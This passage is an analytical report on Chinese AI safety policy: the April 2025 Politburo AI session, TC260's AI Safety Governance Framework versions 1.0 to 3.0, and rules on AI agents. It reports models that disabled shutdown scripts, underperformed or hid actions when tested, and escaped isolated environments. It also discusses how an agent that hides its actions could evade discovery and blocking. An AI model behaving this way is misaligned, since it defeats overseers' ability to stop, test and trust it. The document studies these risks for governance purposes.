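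Lecturers have little room to argue for their own ideas. Several described their experience in *Where 'top student' has a new meaning*, a *China Daily* article (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011). Jia Kang, who had lectured on tax reform, said speakers could not raise points outside their approved notes. Zhou Dadi, an energy specialist, said a lecturer had to offer policy advice but was "not in the position to persuade the top leaders" to take it. Where experts disagreed, he had to tell the leaders which view was mainstream. Zhang Baijia, a Party historian, thought scientists and economists had more freedom than people who lectured on politics.

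These accounts date from Hu's time, and Xi has since tightened control of the sessions. Gore found that Xi cut the number of lecturers from two to one, replaced many scholars with officials, and used his closing remarks to issue authoritative policy statements. Gore compares Xi's sessions to a "political charade". That may be too harsh for a subject like AI, since most Politburo members probably did have something to learn about it.

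After a Politburo study session, Xinhua names the topic and the lecturer and publishes some of the General Secretary's remarks, but it leaves out the discussion, and the public never sees the lecture. The General Secretary's full speech occasionally appears later. In August 2020, for example, the Party's main theory journal published Xi's speech to a November 2015 session on Marxist economics.

A readout is therefore much better evidence of views the leadership had already settled than of a lecturer's influence on the day. Officials in the Party's General Office told reporters in Hu's time that the sessions mattered far more for carrying out policy than for making it. If an expert did persuade someone, it was probably during the months of drafting. Past lecturers told Wu and colleagues that they had three to six months to prepare. On that timetable, work on the AI session would have begun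 between late October 2024 and late January 2025, before CnAISDA's launch in Paris, though later events could still have influenced the wording because Xi's staff could have revised his remarks until the last moment. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk thinks the obvious trigger for the session was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models attracted worldwide attention that winter.

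Lectures can also have a delayed effect. In August 2006 Zhang Li, an education researcher, lectured on education reform, and the following May the government announced free places for trainee teachers at six universities. Jia Kang called the lectures' influence "subtle and imperceptible" and did not think a single lecture could directly shape policy.

### What Xi said in April 2025

The Chinese text in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* (2025) contains six paragraphs of Xi's remarks, about 750 characters in all. About 13 per cent of the characters deal with risk and about 15 per cent with international cooperation. Four of the paragraphs, with about 72 per cent of the characters, deal with development and cover basic research, advanced chips and software, data, industry, funding and talent. These shares slightly understate the attention to regulation,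 because one of the development paragraphs includes a clause on improving how China regulates AI.

The paragraph on risk opens by contrasting AI's opportunities with its risks. English translations call both "unprecedented", but the Chinese words differ. The opportunities are 前所未有 (never existed before), while the risks are 前所未遇 (never encountered before). The second word could describe an AI system that escaped its operators, but it could equally describe a wave of convincing fake videos, and the drafters may have chosen it only to avoid repetition. Concordia AI reports that the Chinese government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI.

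Xi then told officials to speed up work on laws, policies, ethical codes and rules for applications. He also asked them to build systems for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

To guard against loss of control, such systems might include a testing centre that regularly checks whether new models can copy themselves to other machines. It would alert the regulator when one came close, and the regulator would have a plan for cutting off the model's access to computing power. But the same three steps could apply to telephone fraud with cloned voices. The authorities would track the scams, warn the banks and freeze accounts. Xi gave no examples, so the readout doesn't show which kind of danger he had in mind.

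### What had changed since 2018

The Politburo's only earlier study session on AI took place on 31 October 2018, when Gao Wen lectured on the state of the technology and its trends. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the session's readout has two sentences on risk, near the end of a long paragraph about using AI in health care, housing, public security and other services.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
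|---|---|---|
| Topic of the session | Current state and trends of AI | Development and regulation of AI |
| How Xi described the risks | "Potential" | "Unprecedented" |
| What he wanted done about them | Analysis and prevention | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Laws and ethics | Strengthen research; establish and improve rules | Speed up the making of rules |
| What he wanted to protect | The people's interests and national security | Not stated |
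| Slogan | Safe/secure, reliable and controllable | The same |
| International cooperation | Absent | A full paragraph |

By April 2025, Xi's language about risk had become stronger and more practical. The slogan also no longer appeared beside a reference to national security, which weakens Sheehan's case that "controllable" refers mainly to security and sovereignty. Elsewhere in the readout, though, Xi applies the word to home-grown chips and software.

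Much of the rest stayed the same. In both years Xi worried about China's weakness in basic research and core technologies and expressed confidence in its large market and plentiful data.

### Zheng Nanning and the scientists who did not lecture

The Party chose Zheng Nanning to give the lecture, rather than any of the four scientists and scholars most associated with the warnings (Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi). Zheng is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he was president from 2003 to 2014, and works on computer vision and pattern recognition. He belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering and was a delegate to three Party congresses. Concordia AI notes that he has rarely discussed large models in public.

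Zheng has spoken about the dangers of AI, but in general terms. ChinaTalk reports that he called it a double-edged sword and said people had used technology to hold back society and even "cause disasters for humanity". He wanted philosophers, lawyers and other scholars to help address the risks, and he urged scientists neither to exaggerate nor to play down what AI could do. Between 2016 and 2021 he also described giving machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour as one of the field's three great challenges. He presented self-awareness as a research goal, whereas Gao had warned in a 2021 paper that consciousness might let a machine escape control.

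ChinaTalk's contributor concludes that Xi's chosen experts are closer to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who warn of catastrophe, than to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of such warnings. The evidence is thin, because Gao's paper came out almost three years after his lecture and Zheng's remarks about double-edged swords would apply to almost any technology.

Xue had lectured to the Politburo three times, according to Gore's list of sessions. In April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, he was one of three lecturers on trends in science and technology and their use against the disease. In May 2011 he lectured on new strategic industries. His third lecture, on 29 November 2019, was about China's emergency management system, and the Tsinghua SDG Institute, which he co-directs, also announced it. None of the three was on AI, so they show that the Party trusted him as a lecturer but not that he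 had raised loss of control with its leaders. The 2019 lecture is still relevant because emergency management is a likely source of the most specific phrase in the 2025 readout.

### Where the early-warning language came from

ChinaTalk's contributor found that the 2025 readout sounded closer to CnAISDA's Paris text than to earlier policy statements, and took this as a clear sign that the thinking of experts such as Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top". The readout does resemble the Paris text, but it also resembles other texts.

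| Text | Measures | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout, November 2019 | Risk assessment, monitoring and early warning; management of emergency plans | Natural disasters and accidents |
| IDAIS Venice statement, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds; emergency preparedness | AI systems with catastrophic potential |
| Paris text in English, February 2025 | "Set early warning thresholds" | AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
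| Paris text in Chinese, February 2025 | Give early warning (进行预警) | The same |
| Politburo readout, April 2025 | Technology monitoring, risk warning (风险预警), emergency response | AI risks in general |

The Chinese versions of the Paris text's early-warning passage and the 2025 readout share one significant word, 预警 ("early warning"). The readout sets no threshold and does not mention catastrophe or human survival, which was CnAISDA's reason for wanting a warning. A regulator could fulfil Xi's request by setting up a hotline for reporting faulty chatbots, but that would not address the systems that worried CnAISDA's founders.

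The closest precedent is the readout of the 2019 session where Xue lectured. In China Daily's bilingual report of that session, Xi asks for better monitoring, early warning and emergency planning, the same sequence he applied to AI in 2025. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum on the 2025 session, point to two other precedents with similar mechanisms, the 2021 ethical norms and the national emergency response plan that the government revised in February 2025.

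The drafters may therefore have treated AI as one more hazard and applied the usual procedure for floods and factory explosions. This would continue the approach of the 2024 Decision, which listed AI among public safety problems. In that list, only the biosafety clause included early warning, so by April 2025 the leadership had extended to AI a precaution it already wanted for epidemics.

Security officials were another possible source. Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on national security in the Party's theory journal. AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change, and he called for stronger risk assessment and prevention.

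Xue could still have influenced the 2025 phrase, since he is an expert on both emergencies and AI, lectured in 2019, and helped found CnAISDA. But monitoring, warning and response are such standard terms in emergency management that an official could have written it without having read anything by Xue or his colleagues.

### Whose "public good"?

In the readout's last paragraph, Xi said that AI could be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. Xue and his co-drafters had released their report on AI safety as a "global public good" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, and the scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety adopted the phrase that September. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the DigiChina forum that Xi's terminology was "directly borrowed" from international statements such as the one from Venice.

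Xue's group used the phrase to describe *safety*, but Xi applied it to something different. If a developer stops an AI agent from escaping, people in every country benefit, including those who paid nothing. In the Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes, the signatories wrote that because the risks are global, governments must "recognize AI safety as a global public good".

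Xi was describing AI itself as the good. He went on to talk about helping developing countries build technological capabilities and closing the "global intelligence divide". A Chinese company that supplied a language model to Indonesian hospitals would provide the kind of good he meant, even if it had done no safety research.

Xi also used a different adjective, 国际 ("international"), where the Chinese translation of the Venice statement has 全球 ("global"). Xinhua's English report of the session translated Xi's word as "global", which made the two phrases look more alike than they are. ChinaTalk's contributor takes "international" to mean dealings between countries, in which China can favour its partners, whereas "global" suggests the world as a whole. That may read too much into one adjective, and the difference between AI and AI safety is much more important.

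The two ideas overlap. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 Oxford paper with a co-author from Tsinghua, argues that safety requirements should not unduly limit the use of AI to reduce poverty. It also recognises a conflict between sharing safety advances and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Xi's paragraph doesn't mention this conflict. He did ask for common governance rules and technical standards, but these could make Chinese products easier to export as well as safer.

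ChinaTalk considers it plausible that Xi's speechwriters picked up the phrase from Xue's circle. If so, they applied it to a different subject. Xi's later actions also fit the emphasis on sharing technology. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he announced measures to help developing countries build AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026).

### How analysts read the session

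Singer gave the readout the most weight as a statement about safety, calling it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He expected regulation to follow soon and thought CnAISDA was gaining influence. Legislators added the monitoring and assessment of AI risks to the Cybersecurity Law that October, although they may have been planning to do so anyway. Singer was more cautious about CnAISDA by June, when he and his colleagues wrote in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation for economic growth.

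Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET was struck by how little had changed. Xi did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI, and the Party had picked a lecturer from an older branch of the field. These omissions weaken the case that the scientists influenced the session, since those are the systems they were warning about. Readouts can be more specific, as in 2018, when Xi mentioned deep learning and "autonomous operation". However, four days after the 2025 session he visited a centre in Shanghai that concentrates on large models, so he was not ignoring them.

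Wagner and Zhou took a position between Singer's and Toner's. They thought the speech reinforced China's existing policy on AI safety without changing its direction. They found it plausible that frontier risks had been on the agenda, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts were increasingly writing about them, but this was unconfirmed. They doubted that Xi's call for faster rulemaking would make much difference to standards bodies that already had detailed work plans.

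Other readers paid more attention to the paragraphs on development. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read them as a response to American technology controls and summed up the message as "game on for AI supremacy". Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, called the session bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese rival Huawei. He read even the paragraph on international cooperation as an answer to an American plan to ration advanced chips by country. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China was trying to win by using AI throughout its economy rather than by racing to AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought the leadership would accept AGI if it was useful and had basic safeguards.

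Most of these readings are compatible, because the leadership could want both better chips and better safeguards. They conflict over how much fears about frontier AI influenced the paragraph on risk, and the readout is too general to settle that.

Xi came closer to the scientists' language in January 2026, when he raised the danger of losing control of new technologies at a study session on future industries. According to the Party's official list of sessions, the lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy is a member of CnAISDA and also supplies drafters to the CAC. As in 2025, the Party did not publish the lecture.

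## How did loss of control enter the AI Safety Governance Framework?

The Politburo readouts don't explain what losing control of AI would involve, but the AI Safety Governance Framework has done so since its first version. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published that version in September 2024, seven months before the April 2025 session, and has published a new one every September since. The versions aren't binding, but each is more specific about loss of control than the last, which makes it easier to compare the drafters' ideas with the scientists'.

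### The three versions compared

TC260 publishes the Framework in Chinese and English. The table quotes the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and a translation of the Chinese text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The wording of version 2.0 comes from Jiang's *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) and from Sheehan and Singer.

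| | Version 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Version 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Version 3.0, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenario | A future AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | The same, after sudden "leaps" in intelligence | AI already shows "self-accelerating" improvement (自加速); some models have resisted shutdown or hidden their abilities |
| Where it appears | Last of the "ethical risks" | Among the new "derivative" risks to society | Among flaws in the models themselves, and among derivative risks |
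| Governing principles | Four, none about loss of control | A fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control | The same five subjects; the fifth names runaway agents as a prominent risk |
| Countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | "Circuit breakers and one-click control"; humans keep the final decision | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; an appendix on managing agents |
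| Risk grading | Proposed but not worked out | Three factors and five levels | The same three factors, with an appendix on grading |

### From a future threat to reported behaviour

Version 1.0 covers loss of control in one sentence, which says that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. The Chinese text is slightly more cautious than the English, since it says only that this cannot be ruled out. The sentence comes at the end of the list of risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and to having children. Ng pointed out that a draft standard from May 2024 had not specified long-term risks, and she thought it was not yet clear whether the Framework's frontier risks would reach the final standards.

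The list resembles the Beijing red lines of six months earlier, which also covered self-copying and power seeking. Version 1.0 covers two more red lines, on weapons and cyberattacks, in an entry on dual-use technology. Only the red line on deception has no counterpart. The drafters could have heard of the red lines from the senior officials who met the scientists in Beijing. But researchers abroad had been writing about self-copying and power seeking for years, and anyone who had read their work could have written a similar list. The mention of self-awareness, which wasn't in the red lines, is closer to the 2021 paper from Gao Wen's group.

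In version 2.0 the drafters kept almost the same list but added a cause. AI might go through "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", in Jiang's translation, and then compete with people for control. This matters for regulators because a yearly test will probably catch a dangerous model in time if abilities grow steadily, but a sudden leap could come between two tests. Gao's group had made a similar argument about an AI that improves itself. However, the preface to version 2.0 suggests a simpler reason for the change. The drafters wrote that the past year's breakthroughs in reasoning models and small open-source models had been "beyond expectation", and they may have concluded that they could be surprised again.

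Version 2.0 also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks from AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the Framework recognises two routes to catastrophe, the spread of weapons knowledge and loss of control. The paper's own threshold for a catastrophe includes damage of at least billions of dollars, in line with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster relief plan, so officials could use it to treat an escaped AI system as they would a major earthquake.

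The biggest change in version 3.0 is that the preface describes models learning, optimising and recursively improving themselves as an existing trend rather than a future one. The drafters asked whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it, and called for vigilance, but they did not predict that this would happen. Still, self-improvement was the central danger in the 2021 paper, and it now appears on the first page of an official text.

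A separate box in version 3.0 describes what models have reportedly done. Some continued with a task after a user told them to stop, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to do so. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

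The Framework now covers deception, which was missing from version 1.0. The scientists had raised it earlier, in the red lines and again at their Shanghai meeting in July 2025. But the box cites "industry reports" (业界相关报道), not their statements. The scientists and the drafters may simply have read the same test results from AI developers. The Straits Times reported on the day of the release that warnings from researchers at Anthropic, the American AI company, had also drawn attention in China.

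Version 1.0 presented loss of control as a distant ethical question, while version 3.0 lists unexpected behaviour as a flaw in the model, alongside made-up answers and weak safety training. This new position may matter as much as the wording, because engineers can test for a flaw and try to fix it, but few companies would know how to address the possibility that a machine might one day become self-aware.

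The framework still uses *shikong* loosely. In one place it refers to agents whose behaviour is out of control (智能体行为失控), which is close to what the scientists fear. In another, it uses the word for a single robot in a warehouse, or a single vehicle in a fleet, that goes wrong and disrupts the others (单体失控). This second use would cover an ordinary fault such as a broken sensor.

### Principles and countermeasures

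The safety principle, one of four governing principles in version 1.0, covers threats to national security, the public interest and individuals' rights. By version 3.0, it also covers risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). All three versions still put AI innovation first. Version 3.0 describes innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence that calls for guidelines on catastrophic risks.

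Version 2.0 introduced the fifth principle, which is the clearest sign that loss of control had become a separate concern. In version 3.0, the principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. The three terms for monitoring, warning and response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) appear in the same order in the April 2025 Politburo readout. Most of the rest follows Xi's July 2026 speech, as a comparison with MIRI's English extracts shows. So the drafters almost certainly took this passage from Xi. If the scientists influenced it, they did so indirectly, through him.

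Version 1.0, from 2024, may have influenced Xi rather than the other way around. It called for continuous tracking of AI risks, a system for reporting threats, and emergency plans and drills, and Xi called for something similar seven months later. His speechwriters could have taken the idea from TC260, but ordinary emergency planning is just as likely a source.

The countermeasures in version 1.0 were weak. A table at the end pairs each risk with remedies, and the only technical remedy for loss of control is that AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety or health should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". The table lists the same remedy for disruption of the traditional social order. It would have covered the agent that copied itself to keep a website online only if the website belonged to one of those sectors.

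Version 1.0 also contains a more ambitious proposal, that developers or operators register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a certain threshold. The scientists who met near Oxford in October 2023 had asked governments for much the same thing. However, the paragraph containing this proposal begins with testing based on risk levels, which Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had recommended that same month. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) suggests a third possible model for the paragraph, the European Union's AI Act. The drafters could have used any of the three.

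Version 2.0 added ways to stop a system. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters suggested circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker acts automatically when a system crosses a set limit. If an agent began to rent servers without permission, for example, the breaker could freeze its payment account. One-click control would let a person stop the agent directly. Neither works if the system can disable it, as the models that disabled their shutdown scripts had done.

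The appendix on trustworthy AI, also new in version 2.0, lists human control first. It calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". This could mean that an official approves each important action, or only that someone has the right to overrule the system afterwards. Overruling it afterwards would be much cheaper but would offer little protection against an agent that acts within seconds.

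The framework also has a gap on open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, but they find its remedies unsatisfying. One amounts to telling developers to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 states more frankly that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that no one can update or repair every copy. The scientists had raised this problem in London five months earlier.

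The most substantial addition in version 3.0 is an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which is nine pages long in Chinese. The Framework also lists four kinds of weakness in agents: excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Most of these are ordinary security problems. For example, an attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory is misusing the agent, but the operator may still be able to switch it off. Limiting an agent's permissions would help against both misuse and loss of control, for instance by preventing the agent from renting a server and copying itself there.

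### How the risk grading works

Version 1.0 sorted risks by type without saying how serious each one was, as DLA Piper noted. Version 2.0 introduced a scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists its five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Three factors determine the level:

- the application, or what people use the system for;
- the system's level of intelligence;
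- the scale on which people use it.

Suppose a hospital tries out software that reads patients' records and suggests doses of a drug, with a doctor checking every suggestion. The application is dangerous because a wrong dose can kill. But the software only gives advice, and just one ward uses it. A health regulator might grade the risk as considerable, the middle level.

A year later, the software sends its orders straight to the drug pumps in five hundred hospitals. The application is the same, but the scale is larger, and the level of intelligence is higher if the regulator counts the ability to act without approval. One error could now harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. The regulator would have good reason to raise the grade to major or extremely serious and to demand stronger safeguards, such as a dose limit the software cannot override.

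These grades are only illustrative. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it. A transport regulator and a health regulator could therefore give different grades to equally capable systems. Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to write a formal grading standard.

The grading scheme works better for hospital software than for loss-of-control risks. The website agent has a harmless job at a single company, so two of the three factors suggest a low grade, even if the agent is clever enough to escape. A powerful model still in the laboratory has no users. The early-warning thresholds from the scientists' Venice meeting would apply to both, because they depend only on what a model can do. The Framework's "level of intelligence" factor partly reflects this approach, but it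 is only one of three. Version 3.0 keeps all three factors, and its wording allows for others.

### Who wrote the Framework

Version 1.0 names only TC260 as its author and has no acknowledgements. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee gathered opinions from across the AI community, but the text doesn't record whose.

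The CAC guided version 2.0. According to the announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the work. Circuit breakers and emergency plans were therefore close to CNCERT's usual work. It worked with specialist AI institutions, research institutes and companies. According to Sheehan and Singer's summary, the acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, credits only "the Chinese government", working with such bodies.

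Other organisations took the lead on version 3.0. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and mentions other institutes and companies without naming them. Version 3.0 ends with a page of acknowledgements.

Neither announcement names any of the seven scientists and scholars, or the institutions they lead. Sheehan and Singer's description of the contributors to version 2.0 would fit Tsinghua University, where Yao, Zhang and Xue work, or Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it is too general to show that either contributed. The strongest public link is a commentary on version 2.0 that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Zhou's laboratory, wrote for the CAC's website. He wrote it after the text was finished, so it doesn't show that he helped write version 2.0.

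An acknowledgement is good evidence that an organisation took part in some way, whether it sent an engineer to drafting meetings for six months or returned a page of comments. It does not show which sentences the organisation wrote or whether the drafters accepted its advice. Tsinghua has thousands of researchers, so its name on a list would be little evidence of Yao's involvement. Yao could also have influenced the text without an acknowledgement if one of the drafters had read his work or heard him speak.

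Being listed in the acknowledgements does not show that an organisation influenced a particular passage. Version 2.0 lists Huawei, which makes chips and has suffered from American restrictions. Huawei would have had every reason to want the Framework to criticise certain countries for using export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software, as it does. But version 1.0, which has no acknowledgements, already contained that criticism, and almost any Chinese ministry could have written it.

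Geopolitechs observes that scholars still debate AI governance intensely, but that the government has become more cautious and many of these discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". On this view, the CAC uses TC260's annual updates to stay influential without issuing new binding rules. The Framework may also be so open about extreme risks because no company has to obey it, which lets experts write more freely and gives officials less reason to object. If so, the Framework is good evidence of what China's technical experts think, but weaker evidence of what the leadership is prepared to enforce.

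### What the official commentators said

Wang Yingchun described version 2.0 as a "major leap" in the logic of governance. In his account, which Jiang quotes, the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. He wrote that the new version covered humanity's long-term survival as well as familiar subjects such as harmful content. The leap is smaller than he suggested, since version 1.0 already had a line advising users in key sectors to keep AI "subject to human control". Version 2.0 made this a principle for everyone.

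Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought extreme risks were among the most important additions in version 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, he wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His two examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI developing uncontrollable behaviour. He thus grouped misuse with loss of control, as the Framework does by using *shikong* for both. He also praised version 2.0 for moving closer to foreign practice, saying its rules on labelling AI-generated content were in line with American and European approaches.

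The published comments on version 3.0 were more practical. Li Yangchun works at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the two lead drafting bodies, so his explanation comes closest to an author's own. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a television report republished on the state radio website 央广网, he described three layers of checks, in which companies would assess themselves, outside organisations would verify the results, and regulators would re-examine a sample. The tests would change as the technology changed.

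Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology support centre, told the same programme that testing was still inadequate in areas including contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safety guardrails. Better guardrail tests might help to catch a model that ignores instructions, but he didn't make that connection.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, focused on AI agents in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV. In the extracts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he saw a structural change in governance because agents' online actions now have physical effects. In the Chinese version, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he called the Framework a ruler (标尺) that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it isn't compulsory.

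None of the three, as quoted, mentioned AI that improves itself or models that resist shutdown, although version 3.0 discusses both. Wang Yingchun and Hong had been much bolder in discussing a text that covered less. The setting may explain the difference, since Wang and Hong had written commentaries for readers who follow policy, while the comments on version 3.0 were for television news. The officials and institutes who have to apply the Framework may also care most about the parts they already know how to test.

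### Foreign or domestic readers

Parts of the Framework are plainly meant for foreign readers. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and all three versions have an official English text. Version 1.0 proposed an alliance on AI safety governance that would give developing countries a greater say. Version 3.0 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, as an authoritative platform. The timing of version 3.0's release was also useful for diplomacy. That month, Concordia AI published a brief on what the new version revealed ahead of a meeting between Xi and US President Donald Trump.

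If the Framework were mainly a diplomatic document, its passages on loss of control would be weak evidence of official concern, because the wording, like China's signature at Bletchley, might show only a wish to fit in.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers. The CAC released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, an event for Chinese audiences. At the United Nations General Assembly a week later, Chinese diplomats presented a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy. The first version had also led quickly to Chinese technical standards. TC260 had described it as "essential technical guidance" for AI research and use, according to China Daily (2024). The committee released version 3.0 at a later Cybersecurity Week, in Jinan.

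The two audiences may explain different parts of the text. The fifth principle in version 3.0 mentions international consensus and repeats Xi's words, so it would suit a diplomat as well as a regulator. The detailed lists of model flaws and the appendix on agents are of little use in diplomacy, but a Chinese company could use them when building an agent, or an official when inspecting one.

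## Have the warnings changed what AI developers must do?

Version 3.0 of the Framework is not legally binding, and as of early December 2026, no Chinese rule requires developers to test a frontier model for loss of control before releasing it. Since the scientists began their warnings, China has adopted an amended law, an emergency plan and guidelines on AI agents, and companies have made several sets of promises. But the measures that bind developers deal mainly with content, data and cybersecurity, while those that deal with loss of control are voluntary or leave the details to later rules.

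### From binding law to company promises

In the table, "semi-binding" describes a text that carries no penalties of its own but that officials or judges can use when dealing with a company.

| Measure | Force | Who has to act | Does it reach loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Providers of services to the public | No; mainly content, data and users' rights |
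| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Binding | The state | Only through a general task of monitoring AI risks |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Binding on officials | Government bodies | Possibly, as one kind of AI emergency |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, 2026 | Semi-binding | Judges | Indirectly, through liability for harm |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Semi-binding | Regulators first, then companies | Yes, in general terms |
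| TC260 standards | Semi-binding | Companies that regulators assess | Barely |
| Industry commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary | Companies that sign | Since 2025, through a section on frontier risks |
| DeepSeek's risk policy, December 2026 | Voluntary | DeepSeek | Yes, as one of four main risks |

The Cybersecurity Law has the most legal force but requires the least of developers. Under its new Article 20, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens the monitoring and assessment of risks. Because these tasks all belong to the state, a developer that never checks whether its model resists shutdown doesn't violate the article. A ministry could still cite the article as the legal basis for a rule requiring such checks.

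The emergency plan also assigns tasks to officials. It lists AI safety/security among the dangers they should prepare for, so a city government could use it to plan for an AI agent that escapes human control, but it doesn't require the agent's developer to do anything beforehand.

The courts may put more pressure on companies. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must show both that the provider was at fault and that the software did harm. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. If the agent that copied itself to keep a website online disrupted another company's servers, a judge could find the developer at fault for not testing for such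 behaviour. That gives developers a reason to test, but the court acts only after the damage, and compensation would not repair a catastrophe.

Standards have more effect on daily work, because officials use TC260's standard for generative AI when they assess a chatbot. It deals mainly with training data and the chatbot's answers. The planned standard on risk grading would share the Framework's difficulty with powerful models that have no users yet. A newer state-led project also focuses on familiar problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models make up).

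Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed the original industry commitments in December 2024. They promised, among other things, to have teams probe their models for weaknesses. The July 2025 version also covers frontier risks. A company that breaks its commitments faces no penalty beyond possible embarrassment.

### The guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines, given in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, are the closest Chinese regulators have come to turning concerns about loss of control into instructions.

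News reports made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. A Reuters report in The Straits Times said they require developers to get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* calls them rules that "mandate human oversight". In the Chinese text, which Sinocism reproduces, the clause on detection and recovery (提升对智能体非合规行为的发现、干预、阻断、恢复能力) comes under the heading "improve agent toolchains". It sets a research goal and doesn't require any developer to install the resulting tools. A later clause calls for better early warning, intervention and blocking, but doesn't make anyone responsible for them either.

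The four abilities would still be useful against the runaway website agent. Monitoring software might notice that the agent had opened an account with a company that rents servers (discovery). An engineer could pause the agent (intervention), cancel its passwords and payment card (blocking), and then restore the original settings and delete any copies found (recovery). An agent that had learned to hide its actions could evade discovery, and the other three abilities depend on discovery.

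The guidelines do list "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Most of the other items are things an attacker does or exploits, so the drafters may have been thinking more of hijacked or faulty agents than of agents that resist their operators, though the phrase covers both.

The provision on users' authority is more original. The three agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions the agent may make alone. An agent that manages email, for example, might be allowed to sort newsletters alone, need permission to pay a bill, and have to leave closing the account to the user. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent may not go beyond what they have authorised.

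Giving users the final say would rule out many small abuses, such as an agent that buys things its owner never wanted. It offers less protection against loss of control, because a user can formally have that power and still be unable to stop the agent. It also protects only users. An agent that a laboratory runs internally to improve its next model has no customer to overrule it, and the people at risk if it escaped would include many who had never used it.

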